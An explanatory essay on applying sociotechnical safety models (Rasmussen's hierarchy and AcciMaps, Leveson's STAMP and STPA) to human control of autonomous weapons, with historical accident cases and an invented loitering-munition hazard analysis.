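# Sociotechnical Models of Control Applied to Autonomous Weapons

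## Autonomous weapons and the question of who controls them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Its sensors and software determine what it strikes and when. Engineers were building such weapons for navies in the 1970s, and governments have argued in Geneva for more than ten years over how to regulate them. Much of the argument is about whether people still control the force that the weapon uses and, if so, which people.

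When a chemical plant leaks or a rocket leaves its satellite in a useless orbit, safety scientists study the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the people, organisations, rules and machines that together produced the outcome, and not only the person nearest the controls. They treat control as something the whole system does. Jens Rasmussen's risk-management hierarchy and Nancy Leveson's STAMP are two models of this kind, and analysts can apply both to weapons.

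### What an autonomous weapon does

The Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, is the clearest example in service. Its operators launch it towards a general area, where it flies a search pattern until it detects a radar that meets its stored criteria. It then dives into the radar, destroying both. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen counts it among the very few operational weapons over which nobody has any control after launch. The operators know what kind of object the Harpy will hit, but not which one or when. This lack of knowledge is central to the concerns of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). According to its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, sensor data that fit a general "target profile" trigger the strike, and the user may never know the exact target, time or place.

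This definition is broad. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships against incoming threats, meet it without any artificial intelligence. Once a crew has switched them on, they track and fire at whatever approaches within limits of angle and speed set by the operators, and they will destroy a friendly target that fits those limits. Some scholars reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that rewrite their own rules or choose their own goals. Schraagen objects on practical grounds that no weapon now in service would then qualify, and that the Harpy would be just as lethal under the name "highly automated". The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American development of these weapons, uses the broad definition, and common usage follows it. Under this definition, a weapon that can pick its own targets counts as autonomous even while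 someone stands by to override it.

Much military AI instead proposes targets to people. In the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), Georgetown law professor Mitt Regan discusses Israel's campaign in Gaza as an example. In that campaign, algorithms generate lists of individuals and buildings, and a person has to consider all the sources of information before deciding on each strike. This is formally a complete difference from the Harpy, but the difference can shrink in practice. Critics of the campaign argue that an order to hit as many targets as possible, as fast as possible, left people less able to look beyond the list and may have led them to treat the machine's suggestion as reason enough to attack. Regan concludes that a debate about autonomous weapons alone is too narrow. The example is also a warning for that debate, because a person can have full formal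 authority over every strike and still have doubtful control.

### Meaningful human control and the last operator

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. It stands for the demand that people keep enough control over the use of force to direct it and answer for it. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, sets out the report's three elements in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon and why an object was identified as a target. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

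The demand has wide support, but there is no treaty to enforce it. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate one. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia blocked agreement, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them. A group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control. The United States avoids that phrase, and its Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment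 over the use of force".

Neither phrase comes with a test. People usually ask whether the last person before the strike was "in the loop" (approving each attack), "on the loop" (watching and able to step in), or "out of the loop" altogether. They also ask what that operator could see and stop. Trabucco opens with an invented case that raises these questions. A Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and sends its operators a request to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left and no answer, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. The public then debates only whether the operator had meaningful human control.

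An operator can formally pass that test and still control very little. People cannot keep pace with software in a fast engagement, especially when one person is supervising a swarm. In a slow engagement their attention wanders, because the weapon may monitor an area for a long time before anything happens. How the screen presents information matters too. Trabucco suggests that an operator may react differently to a 95 per cent probability that the target is hostile than to a one-in-twenty chance that it is not. Schraagen cites research on automation which found that the better the automation works, the less likely its supervisors are to manage without it when they have to.

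Requiring a person to approve every shot would address some of these problems, but the weapon would no longer be autonomous. Some opponents of autonomous weapons would welcome that. But the strictest readings of human control require an operator to know the whole situation in the target area and be able to abort at any moment. Schraagen, following the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, warns that these readings would also rule out whole classes of precision-guided munitions and ship defences, which might leave civilians worse off.

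### Control across the life of a weapon

Trabucco answers that the public in the Reaper story asks about the wrong moment, or at least about only one of several. Long before an engagement, developers choose the type of system, set limits on its behaviour and decide how it should handle the unexpected. Later, operational planners decide whether to use the weapon in a given place, since a weapon that is tolerable over open sea or desert may be intolerable in a city. The operator becomes involved only after these decisions. In the Reaper story, a campaign planner had authorised strikes in remote areas. Somebody must also have decided, well before the vehicle appeared, that the drone could fire if no answer came.

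Many people help control an autonomous weapon, including testers, lawyers who review it against the law of armed conflict, and commanders and their staffs. Schraagen notes that target selection alone can occupy hundreds of people for months, and even the Harpy searches only for targets its programmers have specified. Schraagen therefore separates what the weapon does by itself after launch from the limits people set beforehand, and finds most of the human control in those limits.

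Regan argues that what a technology contributes depends on how people organise their work around it, so an analysis of the software alone misses most of what can go wrong. The parts of the system also affect one another. Operators may start to rely on a tool for tasks its designers did not intend, or battlefield conditions may come to differ from the model's training data. Fixing only one part can then be useless or make matters worse. Regan follows the weapon from the first decision to develop it through testing and use to retirement, and wants the lessons of use to reach the designers. One group of scholars whom Regan cites divides human involvement into technical, sociotechnical and governance levels, and argues that effective control requires activity at all three before, during and after deployment.

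Brennan Deveraux (2026) takes the idea furthest in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College. He argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them their missions and choose when and where to use them. But if designing and launching a weapon were enough, no weapon could ever be out of control, and the word "control" would no longer distinguish a well-run strike from a disaster. The philosopher Linda Eggert, whom Schraagen quotes, similarly objects that control before activation hardly shows that nobody needs control after it. Schraagen replies that a weapon that surprises its users after launch has not been properly tested. This reply relies heavily on testing, and Schraagen concedes in the same chapter that test conditions often fail to match the conditions of use.

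Trabucco is more careful and does not claim that the three stages add up to meaningful human control. Going further requires a way to tell whether a given designer, planner or operator really had control of anything, and control theory provides one.

### The feedback loop and its four conditions

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature somebody has chosen, and switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off once it has warmed up. In control theory, the thermostat is a controller, and the switching is a control action, a signal that changes what something else does. The temperature readings are feedback, information about the process under control. The thermostat also needs a process model, a representation of that process's state. Nancy Leveson, in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, uses the thermostat to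 show how small a model can be, since it contains only the current temperature and the chosen one. An air traffic controller's model of the airspace is much larger but serves the same purpose.

Suppose somebody mounts the thermostat right above a radiator. The sensor, the switch and the boiler all work perfectly, but the room stays cold because the thermostat's model of the room's temperature is based on the hot air above the radiator. Leveson argues that in most accidents involving software, the software likewise does exactly what its specification requires, and the loss comes from how working parts interact.

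Four conditions follow for any controller, whether it is a device, a program, a person or an office:

- It has a goal, such as a temperature to maintain or a safety constraint to enforce. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold if a hazard is to stay away; one of Leveson's examples is that pilots in a combat zone must always be able to tell hostile targets from friendly ones.
- It has the power to act, which means that it can keep the process within limits in spite of disturbances. Where several controllers share a process, they have to coordinate.
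- It has the ability to observe, because feedback about the state of the process reaches it.
- It has a model of the process: how the variables hang together, what state they are in now and how that state can change. Feedback keeps the model up to date.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management in nuclear power, list the same four conditions under different names: a preference function, controllability, observability and a system model. Timing affects all four. Signals take time to travel around the control loop and processes take time to respond, so a correct order can still come too late to control anything.

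An air-defence crew works in such a loop. The crew watches aircraft on its displays and judges what each one is and what it is doing, and the captain fires or holds fire. In 1988, while fighting small Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Regan describes how the ship's equipment correctly indicated that the aircraft was climbing and that its transponder signal was civilian, but key members of the crew reported a descending aircraft with a military signal. Relying on their reports, the captain feared an attack by an F-14 fighter and authorised two missiles.

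The captain had a goal and ample power to act, but his model of the situation was wrong, partly because of what the crew could observe. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare readings from different moments and calculate the difference mentally or by hand during a battle. A systems engineer had suggested displaying the rate of change, but the final design did not include it. The official investigation attributed the disaster to human error under stress, which is true but incomplete. The missing rate does not explain everything either, since it had no bearing on the crew's mistake about the transponder. But it shows that the designers also had a part in the outcome, because they had shaped what the crew could observe.

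People decided to fire the Vincennes's missiles. With an autonomous weapon, a program makes that decision using its own model of its surroundings, and people supervise the program. Leveson points out that the supervisors then need two models, one of the process and one of the automation. An officer in charge of a Phalanx has to know what is flying near the ship and what the gun will treat as a threat.

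The operator in Trabucco's Reaper story meets these conditions poorly. Fifteen seconds is very little time to form a sound model of a vehicle and its surroundings. The operator's power to act was also unusual, because the drone could go ahead if the operator said nothing. A designer or planner who had made silence count as a refusal would have had more control over that strike than the operator did.

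Models made of such loops describe how people exercised or lost control, not who deserves blame. Leveson calls blame a legal or moral concept rather than an engineering one, and keeps it out for a practical reason, which is that investigators looking for a culprit tend to stop once they have found a suitable one. In a set of aerospace accidents that Leveson analysed, most of the official reports stopped at the operators and never established why the operators had gone wrong. Regan hopes for more from the systems view and suggests that it can ease the worry about responsibility gaps by distributing accountability among everyone who takes part. But having a place in the loop is not enough to give someone a share of the blame, since the engineer who wanted the Vincennes's display to show the rate of change had a place in it too.

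## Two models of layered control: Rasmussen's hierarchy and Leveson's STAMP

In December 1995 an American Airlines jet on its way into Cali, Colombia, turned towards the mountains and crashed. A pilot had typed the letter R into the flight computer to select Rozo, a radio beacon near Cali, but in the computer's database R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. An investigator who explains accidents as chains of events would record that the crew asked for clearance to fly the Rozo approach and that a pilot then typed R. Nobody disputes either event, but why the first led to the second is open to argument. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* lists seven possible explanations. The captain skipped the usual check by the other pilot, or changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path. The approach chart labelled Rozo "R", while the computer required all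 four letters. The computer did not indicate that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest. The airline had not trained its crews for duplicate codes, the supplier of the charts and the database had not told airlines how the two differed, and no worldwide standard covered such databases.

Any one of these completes the chain, so the investigator chooses whether to place the cause in the cockpit or in an office. The chain has no natural beginning either. At Bhopal in 1984, a maintenance worker washed out a pipe without first inserting a safety disk, and the worst industrial accident in history followed. But Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had already eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce, and a similar but less harmful leak had occurred the year before. Leveson argues that if the worker had inserted the disk, something else would have set off the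 disaster. If an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people, an investigator tracing the events back would probably stop at the officer who switched it on, and replacing that officer might do as little good as inserting the disk would have.

### From the law down to the work

Jens Rasmussen began by designing safety systems for hazardous plants at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Accident records led him to study operators' mistakes, then the people who prepare the operators' work, then managers and finally lawmakers. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) treats all of them as parts of one control system. Government passes laws. Regulators, industry associations and unions turn the laws into rules for particular kinds of workplace. A company turns the rules into policy, its managers turn the policy into plans, and the staff act on the hazardous process. Information travels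 the other way. Staff observe the process and keep logs for their managers, managers review operations for the company, the company reports incidents to the regulator, and analyses of accidents eventually reach the government.

People at each level have to interpret the instructions they receive and add detail, because nobody above them can foresee local conditions. Whoever writes an instruction usually has a single task in mind, while the worker has several under way, so people almost never follow instructions exactly. Civil servants who want to strike without leaving their desks do it by following the rules exactly. After an accident it is therefore easy to find someone who broke a rule, often by doing what everyone in the job had been doing for years.

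The levels also change at different speeds, with technology moving fastest, management more slowly and legislation slowest. Rasmussen notes that American regulators needed six to ten years to write detailed prescriptions, which is why they came to rely on a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. Such a duty leaves the details to people who know the work, but it protects workers only if the regulator can see what those people have decided. The American requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is similarly general, and commanders and developers have to interpret it for each weapon.

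The questions Rasmussen wants an analyst to ask about every decision-maker in the hierarchy largely match the four conditions for control. He adds a question about commitment, because a manager can know exactly what the danger is and still spend the money on something else.

### Three boundaries and the drift between them

Rasmussen pictures daily work as movement inside a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. People who cross the safety boundary may not be able to get back. Managers push work away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary. People also constantly try out small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of gas molecules. Under the two steady pressures, these variations add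 up to a gradual drift of the whole organisation towards unsafe practice.

One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The captain believed the doors were closed when he ordered the ship to leave. Long before that, the ship had become less stable because a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and passenger managers had let too many people aboard. Other managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, which required a different docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. Each department was saving time or money within its own work, and none could see the combined effect of these savings.

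Layers of protection can hide the drift. When several defences stand between a mistake and a disaster, breaching one has no visible effect, so nobody notices the breach. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on the shortcuts other people are taking elsewhere.

An armed force has its own versions of all three boundaries, with mission failure in place of bankruptcy. Suppose a headquarters requires operators to confirm each of an autonomous weapon's targets with a second sensor. In a busy month, the operators begin to confirm only the doubtful targets, and nothing goes wrong because the planners have kept the weapon away from towns. Meanwhile, the planners extend the search area towards a town because they believe the operators confirm every target. Each group relies on a safeguard that the other has given up. An inspector who read only the orders would find both safeguards in place,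 because the orders have not changed.

Safety campaigns can counter drift, but only while they continue. Wider margins tend to disappear as people adapt to them; Rasmussen cites studies which found that drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes. He has more hope for making the boundary visible and letting people practise near it. In the invented case, that would mean showing the planners how many targets the operators had actually confirmed.

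### How to draw an AcciMap

In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) trace accidents through the levels with a diagram called an AcciMap. The analyst divides a page into six bands, which from top to bottom show government policy and budgets; regulators and associations; local government and company management; technical and operational management; physical events and the actions of the people present; and equipment and surroundings.

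The analyst then picks a critical event, the moment the hazard is released. In one worked example, a truck carrying oil slid off a snowy road, its tank ruptured (the critical event), and oil ran into a stream connected to a town's drinking water. In the fifth band, the analyst sets out what led to the rupture and what followed. The band below shows the scene, including the narrow road and the boulder beside it. The analyst then works upwards, asking whose decisions shaped each step. The haulage firm had scheduled the transport, a supplier had designed the tank, and a road authority had planned maintenance within a budget that someone else had set. Above them are the dangerous goods regulations and national transport policy. Arrows show which decision influenced which condition.

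Most of the boxes in the upper bands contain ordinary decisions, not errors. A decision belongs on the map if a different choice could have changed the course of events, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Rasmussen and Svedung state that the map is meant to improve systems, not to allocate responsibility. An analyst can combine the maps of several accidents into a general map of a whole activity and use it to chart the people and organizations involved. The analyst can then add the lines of communication among them to find the weak ones.

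The method has spread well beyond industrial plants. *'Remixing Rasmussen'*, by Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, reviews 26 studies from fields that include aviation, public health and policing. The maps contain between 7 and 71 causal factors, with an average of 38. In 15 studies, the analysts did not describe how they built the map, so readers cannot tell whether someone else would have drawn the same one.

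### Safety constraints and the control structure

Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), builds on the upper levels of Rasmussen's hierarchy. She objects that Rasmussen and Svedung return to chains of events when they describe what happened within and between the levels. STAMP instead applies the idea of control all the way down to the machine.

STAMP starts from the claim that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises only from the way parts work together. An engineer can say how reliable a single valve is but not whether it is safe, because that depends on the plant around it. Leveson illustrates this with a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the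 controls as they were. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added the catalyst and begun to increase the water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although every component had met its specification.

The plant lacked a safety constraint requiring cooling water to flow whenever catalyst enters the reactor. In the software, this constraint becomes a rule that the water valve opens before the catalyst valve. Similarly, even if the Harpy's seeker matches radar signals to its stored criteria without error, the weapon can be unsafe if a civilian radar in the search area meets those criteria. Some controller, whether a programmer or a mission planner, has to enforce the constraint that no civilian radar in the search area meets them.

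A control structure is a diagram of everyone and everything that enforces such constraints, arranged in levels. Between each pair of levels, one channel carries orders and limits down, and another carries back information about whether they worked. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) draws two such hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it. Communication between the two matters as much as communication within each, because manufacturers have to tell users what conditions of use they assumed, and users have to report what really happens. The engineers who designed early pacemakers, for example, assumed that an adult patient would lie quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors later gave pacemakers to children, the earlier safety analysis no longer held.

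STAMP requires somebody suitable to be responsible for each constraint. The control structure does not have to be a strict chain of command or have a government regulator at the top. A higher level can set an objective and leave the means to those below, provided that it communicates its priorities clearly and checks the results.

Controllers in offices need process models too. The manager of a refinery needs to know the condition of the safety equipment and the training of the workforce, while the head of the oil company needs a less detailed picture of more sites. Developers also need a model of their own development process. A Titan rocket put a military satellite into a useless orbit because of a typing error in the data loaded into its guidance software. None of the groups involved in testing had tested the software with the real data, and each believed that another group was doing so.

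### Four ways for control to fail

Leveson replaces the search for a root cause with a classification of what can go wrong in a control loop. The classification applies at any level, whether the controller is a government minister or a microchip.

A control action may be wrong from the start or missing because nobody recognised the hazard, or because a procedure no longer suits a process that has changed. Engineers reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 rocket on the Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory, and lost the new rocket shortly after launch. Most often, the controller's process model does not match reality. The Mars Polar Lander's software registered sensor noise as contact with the ground and shut down the descent engines. A correct command can also cause an accident if it comes too early or too late, or stops too soon.

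A good order can also fail to take effect. The signal may not arrive, the equipment may not respond, or the people who receive the order may not follow it. An abort command won't stop a loitering weapon while the enemy is jamming the link. The same kind of failure occurs in development projects when a safety engineer works out the right constraint but never gets it to the designers.

Feedback may be missing, late or misleading. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move and their panel indicated that it had, but the signal showed only that power had reached the valve. Rasmussen and Leveson both repeat a principle of control theory: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." This is a problem for weapons, because an operator can receive a perfect signal that a missile hit its aim point and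 still not know who was standing there.

Finally, coordination between competent controllers can fail where they share a process or where their areas meet. Leveson lists this as a cause of flawed control actions in 2004 and gives it its own heading in 2011. At one steelworks, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. Two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002 after an automatic warning system and a ground controller gave conflicting advice, and one crew followed the system while the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed the same source, they would have avoided the collision. Adding another human supervisor to a weapon can therefore reduce control over it if nobody has settled whose command prevails.

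### The levels of an armed force

Leveson mapped the military control structure for the 1994 accident in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. The structure runs from the President and the Secretary of Defense through the Joint Chiefs of Staff down to the aircraft. Applying it to autonomous weapons in general takes more interpretation, and different armed forces divide the work differently, but the levels correspond roughly as follows.

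| Level in industry | Counterpart in using the weapon | Counterpart in developing it | What passes down | What comes back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Legislature, head of government, defence minister | The same people, mainly through budgets | Laws, treaty duties, money, decisions to use force | Hearings, official reports, public criticism |
| Regulators and associations | Policy and legal offices of the defence ministry | Lawyers who review new weapons, test and certification authorities | Directives, approvals, conditions of use | Incident reports, test and review findings |
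| Company | Headquarters of the service or theatre | Procurement agency, manufacturer's management | Rules of engagement, campaign plans, requirements | Reviews of operations, progress reports |
| Management | Unit commanders and planning staff | Project managers, safety engineers | Mission orders, limits on area and time, design constraints | Mission reports, damage assessments, hazard analyses |
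| Staff | Operators and the officers who supervise them | Programmers, testers, writers of manuals | Settings, activation, commands to abort, software updates | Displays, alarms, logs, test results |
| Work and hazardous process | The weapon in the target area | The weapon under test | Movement and force | Sensor data, observed effects |

The bottom row does not show what is most unusual about an autonomous weapon. The lowest level of Rasmussen's hierarchy is a process that people control, but here that level contains its own controller, the weapon's software. STAMP can represent this because Leveson places an automated controller between the human controller and the physical process. An analyst using the six bands of an AcciMap has to decide whether the software belongs with the equipment or with the actors.

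The row for regulators fits least well. An airline faces external insurers, unions, courts and an aviation authority, whereas much of what regulates a weapon belongs to the ministry that wants to use it. Industrial oversight can also lack independence. Rasmussen found that shipowners influenced the societies that certified their ships, and that competition had stopped underwriters from acting as a check. But in the military case, an analyst should not assume that separate boxes on the diagram represent bodies with separate interests.

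### Choosing between the models

The two approaches overlap so much that an analyst can often use both, and the choice depends mostly on the question. An AcciMap suits an accident that has already happened and an audience that has to understand it quickly. Waterson and colleagues report that practitioners can start drawing one almost at once and that people from outside the field follow the result easily. Rasmussen and Svedung recommend the diagram as a "conversation piece" for interviews with the decision-makers who appear on it. This would help an inquiry that has to get a commander, a lawyer and a software engineer to discuss an accident together. However, a diagram with many causes and arrows becomes hard to read, and its boxes show that a decision had an influence but not which part of a control loop was at fault.

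STAMP is better at that second task, and it can be applied before an accident happens. Leveson derived two procedures from it, STPA for finding hazards in advance and CAST for analysing losses afterwards. She also covers development as fully as operation, whereas Rasmussen and Svedung treat engineering design largely as an input. This matters a great deal for autonomous weapons because their developers make so many of the decisions before any operator uses them. STAMP is therefore the better choice for deciding whether a new weapon is ready for use, or who should answer for a particular constraint.

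STAMP requires more information than an AcciMap. For an AcciMap, the analyst needs an account of what happened and of the decisions behind it. For STAMP, the analyst also has to know which constraints each controller was supposed to enforce, with what authority and based on what feedback. Leveson wrote in 2004 that comprehensive accident reports contain the necessary information, and that a STAMP analysis of a contaminated water supply in Canada took no more resources than a rival analysis based on Rasmussen's framework. By 2011, however, she was warning that accident reports often leave out important causes. For the Iraq shootdown, she used a government audit and two books in addition to the official report. Few military accidents attract that much independent writing, so when official records are secret, the analyst may not have enough information to use STAMP.

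Neither an AcciMap nor a control structure shows drift very well by itself, because each shows the system at a single moment. For a weapon that has been in service for years without incident, Rasmussen's three boundaries are a better place to start, because they direct attention to what crews actually do and to the pressures that have changed it since the last inspection.

### An enemy in the loop, and killing as a purpose

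Both models come from civilian industry, where the disturbances are things like snow, worn parts and falling prices. An autonomous weapon also faces an enemy who studies its control system in order to defeat it. The enemy jams the link between operator and weapon, feeds false signals to the sensors, and learns which objects the weapon will not attack so as to hide behind them.

This undermines some standard remedies. Designers of nuclear plants rely on several independent defences and calculate that these will almost never fail together. An enemy can deliberately make defences fail together, for example with a jammer that disables both a weapon's sensor and its operator's display. Rasmussen's advice to make the boundaries of safe operation visible also becomes riskier, because an adversary who knows the boundaries can exploit them. Shutting down a chemical plant usually makes it safer, but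 shutting down a ship's defensive gun during a missile attack does not make the ship safer.

Measures that protect against the enemy can also break a control loop between friendly forces. In the Iraq shootdown, the fighters carried new jam-resistant radios, whose signals the older radios in the Army helicopters could not receive. Leveson recounts that the fighter pilots had orders to switch to a mode everyone could hear when they met certain types of friendly aircraft, but the list of types omitted the helicopters. STAMP handles this part of the problem well because one part of the system changed while another stayed the same. It is less helpful for predicting what an opponent will try next. For that, an analyst needs people to play the enemy and has to repeat the analysis as the enemy adapts.

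The purpose of an armed force causes a deeper difficulty. Rasmussen defines safety as controlling work to avoid "accidental side effects" that harm people, the environment or investments. Any death in a refinery is such an effect, but an armed force intends some deaths and must prevent others. A single strike can cause both kinds, so the pressure to produce and the duty to be safe apply to the same act. The boundary also moves, because the law of armed conflict allows a commander to accept more incidental harm to civilians when the expected military advantage is greater. An engineer can write a temperature limit into a reactor's software, but no comparable number exists for excessive harm, so the constraint has to include somebody's judgement.

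Rasmussen and Svedung use weapons to explain feedback control. A gunner firing ordinary artillery has to calculate everything in advance, because any change after firing will make the shell miss. For a target-seeking missile, the planner only needs to specify the target and know the missile's range, speed and agility, because the missile corrects its own course. This feedback loop guides the missile to whatever target it was given, and works just as well if that target is a bus. Control that protects civilians needs a second loop around the missile's own, in which someone finds out whether the target was a proper one and can act on the answer.

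Somebody has to decide which deaths count as losses before anyone can draw that outer loop, and the models do not supply this decision. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies Leveson's model to systems that contain AI, likewise assumes that more capable systems exist and leaves aside whether anyone should train or deploy them. An analyst who adopts an armed force's own list of unacceptable outcomes also adopts its omissions. If the list includes friendly troops but not civilians, the resulting control structure can be otherwise complete and still give nobody the task of protecting civilians.

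## Setting the boundary and drawing the control structure of a weapon

STPA, Leveson's procedure for finding hazards before anything has gone wrong, has four steps, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in a handbook for practitioners. The analyst first names the losses, hazards and safety constraints, then draws the control structure, then looks for unsafe orders, and finally looks for the reasons why someone might give them. The later steps can correct some early mistakes. For example, if an order is plainly dangerous but leads to no hazard on the list, a hazard must be missing. But an order looks dangerous only to someone who minds the outcome, so an outcome that nobody has listed as a loss may never come up again.

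### An invented example

The weapon and numbers in this example are invented. An army wants to destroy vehicles carrying air-defence radars somewhere in a 10-by-10-kilometre area. It launches eight loitering munitions, which search the area for 40 minutes while one operator supervises them. When a munition detects something that fits its target profile, it sends the operator an image, which arrives 5 seconds after the detection. The operator needs 15 seconds to judge the image, and an abort order takes another 5 seconds to reach the munition. The munition strikes 20 seconds after the detection unless an abort order arrives first. Planners chose the area using a map of civilian traffic, which intelligence staff update every six hours.

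The operator can override the munitions but does not approve their attacks, so this is an autonomous weapon under the broad definition.

### Which outcomes count as losses

Leveson and Thomas define a loss as any outcome that is unacceptable to people with a stake in the system, such as a death, a failed mission or a leaked secret. The analyst lists these stakeholders, asks what each of them values, and defines a loss for each thing they value. In industry, managers, regulators or customers may decide the final list of losses. The customer for a weapon is an armed force, but many of the people with most at stake live in the area the weapon will search. They will not be present when the list is decided, so somebody else has to include their deaths.

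The loss is better described as the death or injury of civilians, and of soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, than as "unlawful killing." Whether a killing was unlawful depends largely on what the attackers knew and what precautions they took. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) quotes alliance doctrine under which lawyers judge a targeting decision by the precautions that were reasonably feasible at the time, not by hindsight. Suppose the munitions in the example destroy a bus even though everyone involved took every reasonable precaution. The strike may well have been lawful, and an analyst who had listed only unlawful killing would then record no loss. Leveson and Thomas also warn against including causes such as human error in the description of a loss, and "unlawful" includes a cause of that kind. The army can still accept some risk of these deaths and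 injuries, but it then has to say so.

Friendly fire should have its own entry, separate from civilian harm, because the information that prevents it comes from different people. Intelligence staff may know where civilians drive, but only the friendly units and their headquarters know where those units are.

Escalation is harder to include among the losses, because a foreign government decides whether a stray strike will widen the war. Leveson and Thomas accept losses that depend partly on things outside the designers' control, as long as the hazards are within it. An army can keep its munitions from crossing a border, even though it cannot control the neighbouring state's response if they do. Escalation therefore belongs on the list of losses whenever the analyst can name a state of the weapon that might provoke it.

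A missed target belongs on the list of losses alongside civilian deaths, though some readers will object. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), which analyzes a flight test with a neural network controlling the aircraft, counts loss of mission among its five kinds of accident. If mission loss were left out, a munition that never launched would count as the safest, and the analyst would not notice where the pressure to strike conflicts with the duty to hold back. Stakeholders can rank the losses, so listing both does not make them equal.

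### Suppliers, allies and legislators

A system has no natural boundary, so the analyst has to choose one. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. For example, the engineers of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot control the wind that would carry it to a town, so the release is a hazard of the plant and the wind is part of its environment.

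For a weapon, the "designers" are whoever commissions the analysis and can act on it, so the boundary depends on who they are. If a defence ministry commissions it, the suppliers belong inside, because the ministry can write requirements into their contracts, ask for test data and refuse delivery. An ally belongs partly inside. The ministry can agree with the ally on how to exchange the positions of troops, so the liaison officers and shared procedures are part of the system, but the ally's own training is not. Legislators, by contrast, control the ministry. The ministry's own analysis can place parliament at the boundary, as a source of laws, money and questions, but an analysis for a parliamentary inquiry has to put it inside, because parliament may be the only body able to enforce a constraint on the ministry.

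A hazard is a state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment, so the analyst has to assume the worst of everything outside the boundary. Leaving someone outside therefore does not make the analysis easier. If the ally is outside, the analyst must assume that its troops could be anywhere in the search area without notice. Civilians and the enemy are always outside because the army does not command them, so the analyst must also assume that a bus may appear on any road and that the enemy may park a radar beside a clinic. Likewise, an analyst who leaves a supplier outside should not assume that its sensor works.

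### Hazards and constraints for the example

Leveson and Thomas give several rules for writing hazards. A hazard must describe a state of the whole system, so "the camera fails" and "the operator is tired" are possible causes, to be identified in later steps, rather than hazards. It must also be a state that people want to prevent. Flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because aircraft are built to fly. For the same reason, an armed munition over the search area is not a hazard in itself. The description of a hazard should not include the word "unsafe", because it is meant to define what is unsafe. Seven to ten hazards are usually enough.

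For the invented weapon, a first list of losses could read:

- L1: Civilians, or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, die or suffer injury.
- L2: Friendly or allied troops die or suffer injury.
- L3: The conflict spreads to another state or becomes more intense.
- L4: The enemy's radars survive.

The analyst then writes the hazards and turns each one round to get a constraint.

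| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H1: A munition is diving on something other than an enemy radar vehicle | L1, L2, L3, L4 | C1: Munitions must dive only on enemy radar vehicles |
| H2: A munition is diving on a radar vehicle whose crew has surrendered, or which has more civilians nearby than the commander has accepted | L1 | C2: No munition may dive on such a vehicle |
| H3: A munition is diving on a target close to friendly or allied troops | L2 | C3: Munitions must keep a minimum distance from friendly and allied troops |
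| H4: A munition is still armed outside the search area or after the 40 minutes | L1, L2, L3 | C4: Munitions must disarm at the edge of the area and at the end of the period |
| H5: The munitions are passing over enemy radar vehicles that they could properly strike | L4 | C5: Munitions must strike the radar vehicles that meet all other constraints |

A second layer of constraints covers what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. For instance, if a munition starts to dive on something other than a radar vehicle, somebody or something must detect the error and divert the munition before it hits. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the most capable AI systems, builds its constraints the same way but uses three layers. The second and third set out how the system must respond once a hazard has occurred.

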